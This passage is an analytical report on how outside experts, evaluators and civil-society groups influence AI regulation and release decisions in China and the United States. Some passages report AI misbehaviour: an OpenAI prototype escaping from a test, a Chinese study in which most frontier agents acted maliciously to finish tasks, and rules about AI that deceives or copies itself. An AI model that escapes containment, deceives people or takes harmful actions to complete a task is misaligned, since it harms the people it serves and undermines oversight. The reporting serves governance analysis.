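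Eight of the 31 risks concern political and public-order offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Chinese providers therefore have to test for discrimination, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice a company decides for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk in its model. The 2024 document also tells providers to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, but sets no test or pass mark for either.

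| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a rule | The CAC and other agencies | Send written comments, usually within about a month |
| Writing the standard | TC260 | Submit a proposal, or join a working group if admitted |
| Testing the service | The company | Carry out the tests, if the company hires them |
| Reviewing the filing | The CAC | Nothing formal |
| After launch | The CAC and the courts | Complain to the authorities, or sue over harm to themselves |

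At the last step, any user may complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the 2023 measures, though the measures don't promise a reply. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges how to handle disputes over AI. A person can ask a court to order a provider to stop a service that is violating, or is about to violate, rights such as control over their image, voice or reputation. The person must have evidence and show that delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. The order may not go further than necessary, according to the text in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*. An outsider can therefore sometimes get part of a service blocked, but not on the grounds that the underlying model is dangerous to other people.

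### Open weights and internal use

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. The 2023 measures regulate services, so a developer that only publishes weights does not appear to need a filing, but a company that downloads them and runs the model for the Chinese public does. The CAC may therefore examine a chatbot closely without deciding whether the developer should have released the underlying model. People abroad can also download that model without any of the safeguards required in China.

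The Supreme People's Court also told judges to consider the differences between open and closed models when they assign responsibility for harm. A developer that gives away code and publicly explains its functions and risks may escape some liability. This could encourage developers to disclose more, though the rule would apply only if someone sued.

The filing procedure also does not cover internal use, because the 2023 measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese company's research prototype escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the CAC would not have reviewed it through a filing.

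Newer rules on research ethics partly fill this gap. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that an institution can outsource its reviews to a service centre, but the same centre may not do both reviews of one project.

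This is the closest Chinese equivalent to the review boards that can stop a drug trial. The general rules on research ethics, from 2023, require such committees to include someone from outside the institution. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is exploring a service centre of its own, is a research institute under the same ministry that led the new rules. A reviewer from outside the company may therefore still not be independent of the state.

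### Standards committees, alliances and laboratories

The CAC usually writes regulations in general terms and leaves the details to standards. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) gives the example of the 2023 measures, which required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but included no way to measure this. Months later, TC260 set out how to test training data and answers. People who help write such a standard can affect every company that has to meet it.

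Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety and publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter, is now a member of TC260's working group on AI safety. Concordia can argue for better tests, but membership does not let it inspect a particular company's model. TC260 has published a 90-page report on AI agents, which describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data or unauthorised use of tools, but some of the suggested measures would limit an agent's autonomy or let people interrupt it.

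Companies have made voluntary promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT leads. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for risks and maintain safety teams. The alliance can't fine a member that breaks these promises. According to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, a speaker at the plenary called for more industry self-regulation.

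State-linked laboratories contribute tests and tools. Shanghai AI Laboratory has released a system that flags unsafe behaviour by agents and explains how the failure arose. State institutions also publish critical findings. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned operator China Mobile tested ten frontier models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. That rate depends heavily on how the researchers designed the dilemmas, and no rule requires a developer to respond to it.

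The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings many of these institutions together. Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others launched it in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described it that year as an "engagement platform" for international discussions that was not yet set up to do significant research, evaluations or policy work of its own. Foreigners often call it China's AI safety institute, but the comparison with its British and American counterparts is misleading.

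By July 2026 the association was talking more about evaluation. At a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, researchers from member institutions presented safety tests and a scheme for rating how well an organisation manages safety. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. The association promised to advance evaluation research and promote standards, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The association is not known to have any part in deciding which models reach the Chinese market.

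### Limits on independent groups

Chinese nonprofits normally have to register with the civil affairs authorities, and most need a government body to sponsor and supervise them. Officials can refuse to register a group if a similar one already exists in the area. Since 2017 a separate law has put foreign nonprofits under police supervision and barred them from political activities. A digital-rights group that planned to campaign against the CAC's decisions would struggle to find a sponsor.

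Such a group could not easily go to court either. Chinese law lets established environmental organisations sue polluters on the public's behalf, but in consumer cases that right belongs to official consumer associations and prosecutors. In personal data cases, organisations approved by the CAC can also sue. On 6 November 2026, lawmakers adopted a law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Outsiders can pass evidence to prosecutors, who decide whether to sue.

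The limits apply more to organised pressure than to discussion of AI risk. Chinese experts warn publicly about extreme risks, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including a warning that AI might one day replace humankind and cause its extinction. In April 2026 several of the country's science associations also published a joint initiative on keeping AI safe and useful to the public, China Daily reported. They published it through the China Association for Science and Technology, which the Communist Party leads, and the association's announcement praised China's existing approach.

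### The 2023 rules before and after consultation

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. The final measures, published in July, were much easier for companies to comply with. The draft had covered research and development as well as public services, but the final measures left out work that does not reach the public.

The draft had also required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final measures require providers to take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. Providers no longer have to guarantee that their training data is true, only to improve its quality. The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and the draft's own scale of fines.

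DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) calls these revisions significant, but the public record doesn't show who was responsible for them. The CAC is not known to have published the comments or explained which ones it accepted. It issued the draft alone, but agencies that promote industry and science, such as the National Development and Reform Commission, joined it in issuing the final measures. Those agencies may have demanded a milder text regardless of the public comments. The revisions are therefore poor evidence that outsiders influenced the text, although they are good evidence that a Chinese draft can change substantially during consultation.

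### AI companions in 2026

The rules on human-like AI services can be traced back to an American lawsuit. Chinese policy experts often discussed Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. According to Singer and Sheehan, that attention led a standards body to list emotional dependence on AI among the risks in its September 2025 safety framework. Three months later, the CAC published draft rules to address the same risk.

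The consultation ran from 27 December to 25 January, and the CAC and four other agencies adopted the final rules on 10 April. The table combines Singer and Sheehan's account of the draft with Concordia's comparison of the two texts.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules | Earlier public proposal or criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that imitate human personality and interact emotionally | Those that offer continuous emotional interaction, but not tutors or office assistants | Hong Yanqing had proposed a precise test of emotional interaction |
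| Users who mention self-harm | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Jeremy Daum had warned that a sudden human presence could make matters worse |
| Protection of minors | One "minor mode" | Several modes for different ages, and parental consent for those under 14 | No named source known |
| Virtual partners for minors | A guardian's permission | Banned | No named source known |

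Hong, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed that a conversation count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system detected the user's emotions, the results affected its answers, and it replied in a consistently empathetic style. An ordinary chatbot might then fall under the rules during one conversation but not the next. The final rules are narrower than the draft, which is consistent with Hong having persuaded the CAC, but instead of his test they rely on continuous interaction and exempt whole types of product. His test could still appear in the TC260 standard that will accompany the rules.

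Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, criticised the exact duty that the CAC removed, so his comments match the change more closely. But companies also had a strong reason to oppose the duty, since they would have needed staff ready to enter sensitive conversations at any hour. Concordia had expected the CAC to drop requirements that companies would find hard to meet at scale. None of the accounts quotes the CAC crediting Daum, Hong or any company, so their influence remains unproven. The stricter rules for children are even harder to trace. Some commenters may have asked for them, but the Chinese state has limited children's video gaming for years and may not have needed persuading.

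The effect on products is much clearer. Tencent removed the AI companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July, the day the rules took effect, Alibaba and ByteDance shut down the equivalent features in their chatbots, Qianwen and Doubao. Sixth Tone reports that ByteDance gave users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app where they could still have an AI companion. Companies had already been tightening control over their companions because of suggestive content, which may explain part of Tencent's decision. Caixin Global (2026) attributes Alibaba's and ByteDance's changes to the rules.

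In the United States, OpenAI said it would go ahead with a plan for sexual chats even though its expert council opposed it. In China, experts helped put emotional dependence on an official list of risks. Within a year, the CAC had made three of the largest technology companies withdraw products, though it could just as easily have ignored the list.

### The unfinished AI law

China still has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission promised faster work on a comprehensive one. The State Council, China's cabinet, had made a similar promise in its plan for the year. Under the national legislature's more cautious 2026 plan, the bodies concerned were to proceed with research and drafting, and lawmakers would consider a bill "as appropriate" (Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both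 plans). Cities and provinces are passing or drafting their own rules, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine 瞭望, presents these as trials for national regulation.

Without an official draft AI law to comment on, scholars have written their own. A group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in 2023, and groups at the China University of Political Science and Law, Nanjing University and Zhejiang University followed. The Nanjing draft is 13 pages, less than half the length of the first two. It sets out broad principles and leaves the details to later regulations.

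The Zhejiang draft, published in October 2026, shows that scholars also bring companies' complaints into the debate. Academics interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) thought the draft would protect users while reducing duplicated compliance work, pre-launch procedures and the burden on small firms. If lawmakers adopted these ideas, outside experts would have helped make releases easier.

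Members of the national legislature offer another route. Quan Heng and several other deputies proposed an AI law at the 2025 session, and the legislature's website republished a newspaper report on the proposals, according to Geopolitechs (2025). Other experts oppose any such law, arguing in two state media articles in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" and that a single law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. The debate has been public, but nobody outside the government can force a decision.

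### What Chinese developers publish

No leading Chinese developer is known to publish outside evaluators' findings when it releases a model, as American companies sometimes do in their system cards. A company may hire an outside firm to do the safety assessment for its filing, but the report goes to the CAC. A user who sees a filing number on an app knows that the service passed, but not who tested it or where it did badly.

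Chinese companies also publish less about their safety plans. METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, and none of the companies was Chinese, although the Chinese developer Zhipu had joined the Seoul pledge to publish a framework.

Peer review has produced some extra disclosure. DeepSeek added information about training data and safety to its paper on the R1 model in response to reviewers' comments, before *Nature* published it in September 2025. Most outside evaluators can't count on getting a response. But people had been using R1 since January, so the review could not affect its release.

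Many Chinese models have open weights, so outsiders can test them, as METR has, and publish whatever they find without negotiating redactions. But they can begin only after release.

### How much does expert advice count?

On a favourable reading, Chinese experts have more influence than their American counterparts because they enter the process earlier and their advice binds more companies. A scholar on TC260 can help define a test before a company finishes its product, and every provider covered by the resulting rule then has to take the test into account. American companies usually consult outsiders about one product at a time and may disregard the advice. The companion rules support this reading, at least for the choice of which danger to regulate.

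A sceptic would say that officials listen to experts when the advice suits them. The state chooses who sits on the committees, which questions they consider and which answers become binding. The 2024 standard fits this view because it sets pass marks for political content, while providers are only asked to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The softening of both sets of rules fits it too. Singer and Sheehan note that regulators have been simplifying compliance for three years to avoid damaging China's competitiveness. American opponents of regulation have the same worry about the United States.

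A Chinese scholar can criticise a draft, but has no independent legislature or campaign coalition to turn to when officials don't listen. Rights groups unhappy with the EU's Code of Practice had allies in the European Parliament. This difference matters even if, as a defender of China's system could argue, officials everywhere prefer convenient advice. The favourable reading is more convincing about how much advice matters once the state has adopted it, and the sceptical reading is more convincing about which advice the state adopts.

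The cases so far can't settle whether Chinese experts can secure changes the government would rather avoid, because each change either helped companies or matched existing state policy. A general AI law could be a harder test. The Nanjing draft would give rights to people affected by AI, and four of its articles would restrict the state's own use of AI. If those articles survived in an official bill, that would be much better evidence that experts have this kind of influence.

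## What limits outside groups, and the case against giving them more say

A law can entitle outsiders to inspect a model or to receive an answer from its developer, but they still need money and specialists to do the work. Most rights groups are short of both, and even the best-funded evaluators struggle to keep up with the companies.

### Who pays for the work

The evaluator METR announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026, far more than its first large institutional grant of about $17 million, described in its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). But private investors put about 4,000 times as much, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That total covers the whole industry, but even a tenth of it going to frontier developers would be about 400 times METR's new commitments.

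Executives can also spend their own money on politics. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* reports that in September 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund. That is more than a third of what donors had promised METR.

METR's funding comes from donations by foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an undated post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to them within limits, for example from people who were not senior decision-makers.

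Other groups depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. An evaluator can also have a commercial tie to the company it examines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would host evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture inside the company. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

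Many rights groups rely on foundations and government aid, and the United States froze or ended much of its foreign assistance in early 2025. Statewatch's *UN report warns of “existential threat” to civil liberties* cites a survey from that February, which found that 55% of NGOs had lost staff. The survey covered NGOs in general, so it doesn't show how many AI campaigners lost their jobs.

More money is coming from the AI industry. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that some of it will go towards reducing AI's effects on jobs and on mental health, especially children's. The grants could pay for valuable work, but a children's charity that accepts one may hesitate to campaign against ChatGPT.

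### People and computing power

Barnes, who runs METR, has said she is short of talent rather than money. METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Most charities could not pay nearly that much. The researchers METR wants can also work for a developer, where they would probably earn more and see the newest models every day.

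Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's law on independent verification, says the whole field consists of a few dozen evaluation organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. A strict ban on such ties might leave almost no qualified evaluators.

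Outside evaluators also depend on developers for computing power. Developers own or rent the machines that run frontier models, and METR uses large amounts of their computing power for free. The thieves who stole METR's API key in March 2026 used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. According to METR (2026), it didn't notice sooner partly because its own tests routinely use so much. At that rate of use, an evaluator paying full price would need about $10 million a year.

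Some useful tests need far fewer resources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), for example, tested four chatbots in less than 12 hours each. A rights group with someone who knew how to design a similar test for discrimination could run it from an ordinary account, but that account would not let it examine an unreleased model.

### Weeks to test, weeks between models

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic took 11 weeks. An equally thorough study of an OpenAI model could therefore end just as the company replaced it.

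Evaluators who test a model before launch usually have far less time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra but received four, and had to narrow its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

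Public consultation is even slower. Microsoft allowed six weeks for comments on its draft code of conduct and about two more months to revise it. The EU's Code of Practice took most of a year. Nobody could repeat either process for every new model, so a consultation is more useful if it sets rules that apply to several successive models. Evaluators can save time by testing early checkpoints or by staying inside a company between launches, but only a handful have that access.

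### How many groups try

CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society organisations, surveyed its members about AI for its 2026 report, *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. Only 17% of respondents seek to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated, and nearly half do no such work.

CIVICUS's *Introduction and Methodology* reports 293 survey responses, so 17% is about 50 organisations. The researchers also interviewed seven experts and held a discussion with eight representatives of member groups. The respondents were CIVICUS members who chose to answer, so the percentages may not hold for civil society as a whole. The low figure is unsurprising, since few organisations of any kind specialise in AI. It matters more that about a third of respondents would like to influence AI but don't.

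Their reasons are mostly practical. A Ugandan group said it could not afford to attend the main conferences. A Nigerian respondent said the country lacked local experts who could audit AI systems for bias, so campaigners "cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers". Of the respondents, 45% also complained that organisations don't disclose when and how they use AI, and 38% that developers don't explain how their systems work. In some countries, criticising the government's use of AI can get an organisation shut down.

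Few governments give these groups a regular way to take part in AI policy. Of the 135 countries covered by the Global Index on Responsible AI, only 36 (27%) have a working mechanism for including civil-society organisations, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

The overall scores in *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) are a poor guide to participation because they combine 38 indicators, including the cost of devices and the share of low-carbon energy. France scores 70.32 out of 100, the United States 53.34 and China 43.58. The data stop in September 2025, before the EU appointed its Advisory Forum. Even a country with an excellent participation mechanism might offer no help with a release, because the participation indicator covers government policy rather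 than companies' decisions.

### What outsiders can do without a government

The RAND report *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests where groups might put their effort when the state doesn't act. It draws on a literature review, interviews with practitioners and observation of five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out their response to an imagined crisis. It identifies measures possible under existing law and market conditions and sorts them into three roles.

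The first role, managing technical risk, falls mainly to companies that build or use AI. They should have, for example, a separate risk function and a formal route for staff to escalate concerns. The second role, rewarding safer developers, belongs to large customers, investors and insurers. Unions, charities, professional bodies and community organisations appear mostly in the third role, preparing workers and communities for disruption and providing credible information about AI.

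That third role could do a lot of good, but it comes too late to affect the release decision. The second is a more promising way to change a launch. A hospital group could refuse to buy a model until an independent evaluator had tested it, and a union could press its members' pension fund to ask for the same. The developer would then lose money by skipping the test. RAND calls its findings early, and they rest on interviews and games, so they show that such measures are plausible but not that they work.

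### What the split between rights and safety groups costs

Rights groups and safety groups compete for limited attention from officials and companies, who can satisfy one side while neglecting the other. For example, rights groups had to fight to keep discrimination in the EU's Code, and none of OpenAI's first four embedded assessors is known to be studying discrimination.

The Global Index shows the same pattern. Safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI policy, but much of it concerns technical safeguards. Only 49 of the 135 countries have a framework that deals with AI-assisted misinformation and violence.

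Funding may widen the split. Disha Verma, who works on technology and rights in India, told CIVICUS that funders support people who want to build a safety institute or add guardrails. Of research arguing that the police or welfare offices shouldn't use AI at all, she said, "There is no money for that research." She is one interviewee describing one country, but her account fits OpenAI's choice of assessors. A company can improve its product using a finding about a faulty safeguard, but has much less use for a finding that nobody should buy the product.

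The joint positions of 2026, such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the evaluators' conditions for embedded assessment, have narrowed the split on general demands. They make it harder for a company to dismiss outside scrutiny as one faction's cause.

They settle much less about the work itself. The evaluators' conditions, for instance, call for several organisations with different expertise but don't guarantee that any will look for discrimination. If a company offers 20 days and access for six people, the two sides still have to decide whether those people should look for bias or sabotage. The alliances also don't include everyone affected. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* calls for coalitions on AI governance to bring in more unions, artists, environmental and anti-racist movements, and groups from the Global South.

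### Nobody elected them

Even if outside groups had all the money, staff and time they needed, many people would still have serious objections to giving them power over releases.

Voters can neither elect nor remove the staff of METR or Access Now. A company that releases a harmful product can lose customers and end up in court, and a politician who bans a useful one can lose an election. A campaign group that blocks a useful product faces no comparable penalty. Its donors may even reward it, and the people who would have benefited from the product may never learn what they missed.

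A group may also fail to represent the people it claims to speak for. OpenAI's well-being council unanimously opposed sexual chats for adults, but its members were experts, and the adults who wanted the feature had no part in choosing them. Small organisations in poorer countries told CIVICUS that international discussions of AI rarely include them because of travel costs, visa rules and the dominance of English. The groups that attend often have an office in Brussels or Washington.

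These are good arguments against letting private groups veto a launch on their own authority, but much weaker ones against requiring companies to inform outsiders or answer them. An evaluator doesn't need to be elected to show that a safeguard fails. A company that had to reply could still reject a demand it thought unreasonable, and the public could read both sides.

Even a power to block can be legitimate if elected lawmakers grant it and set its limits. Unelected review boards can stop a drug trial, but they apply published rules within a narrow field, and a legislature can change those rules. Company executives are also unelected, and the decisions that worry outsiders most can harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

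Representation is harder to fix. Anthropic's panel of about 1,000 American adults represented the public much better than any campaign group does, but a random sample of adults can't find a flaw in a model's protection against biological weapons. A fair system would probably need specialists to measure the risks and the public to help decide which ones are acceptable.

### Donors with an interest in the result

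In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged on X that METR ultimately depends on Anthropic's success. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife had moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, and Bass claimed that their wealth reached METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR names neither organisation among its main supporters, but that list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors are hard to trace.

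The incentives of outside evaluators are a concern whether or not Bass is right. Evaluators need access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Many of their donors believe AI could cause a catastrophe and may prefer to fund alarming results. These pressures push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

METR's recent work is some evidence against the charge that it protects Anthropic. Its November report concluded that the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated how fast the company was accelerating, a finding that would embarrass a company that wanted a lenient evaluator. But a critic who suspects METR of exaggerating danger could cite the same report as support, so one evaluator's good record isn't enough to show that it is unbiased. If several organisations with different donors examine the same model, readers can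 see where they agree.

The employees who would otherwise judge a model alone have a larger conflict of interest than outside groups do, since many own shares in the company that wants to launch it. Doubts about outside groups' donors are therefore a reason to demand disclosure and more varied funding, perhaps through the industry levy Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, but not a reason to put more trust in a company's unchecked judgement.

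### Leaks

An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets belonging to each of them, and usually has a much smaller security team than any of them. In May 2026, for example, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, spent weeks probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally left open a route to a database of unpublished test data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some output from sensitive models had got in by mistake.

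An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which fixed it and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any private data. METR avoided harm partly through luck. A thief who obtained details of a training method could help a competitor or a hostile government, and that harm would be irreversible.

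METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who can see the most sensitive material, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). The risk falls further when embedded evaluators use the developer's laptops, because the secrets stay on systems the developer controls.

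The remaining risk is a good reason to limit the deepest access to a few well-protected organisations, but it has little bearing on most of what rights groups ask for. For example, OpenAI could publish its reply to an expert council, or explain why it rejected a public comment, without revealing anything about how it trains a model.

### Delay while rivals proceed

Delaying a release harms people who could have used the better model, even if no competitor exists. The model might help a doctor reach a diagnosis or a hospital find a hole in its computer security. Rivalry between countries adds to the harm. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nations that fall behind in AI risk losing economic advantages. American rules don't slow down a Chinese laboratory, which can publish its models' weights for anyone in the world to download. If American companies wait a month before every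 release, customers may switch to models that no American evaluator has examined. The United States could then lose both its lead and its influence over how safe the world's AI is.

How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. SecureBio would have had about three more weeks to test Astra if it had received the full 20 business days. Part of that time could have overlapped with OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI could have given hospitals and other defenders early access in the meantime, as the White House's June order allows. OpenAI twice chose to halt some of its work for a similar length of time in 2026. No public estimate shows that the United States would lose its lead if a launch waited a few weeks, and a developer can usually keep working on its next model while outsiders test the current one.

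Chinese companies also face delays because they need state approval for public chatbots. But models with published weights apparently avoid this check, and they are the easiest for people abroad to adopt.

The objection is much more convincing against a long or open-ended halt. A moratorium like the one rights groups demanded in September would give competitors years to catch up if only American companies observed it. Its supporters called for a global moratorium partly for this reason, but nobody has yet shown how the United States and China could each check that the other had stopped.
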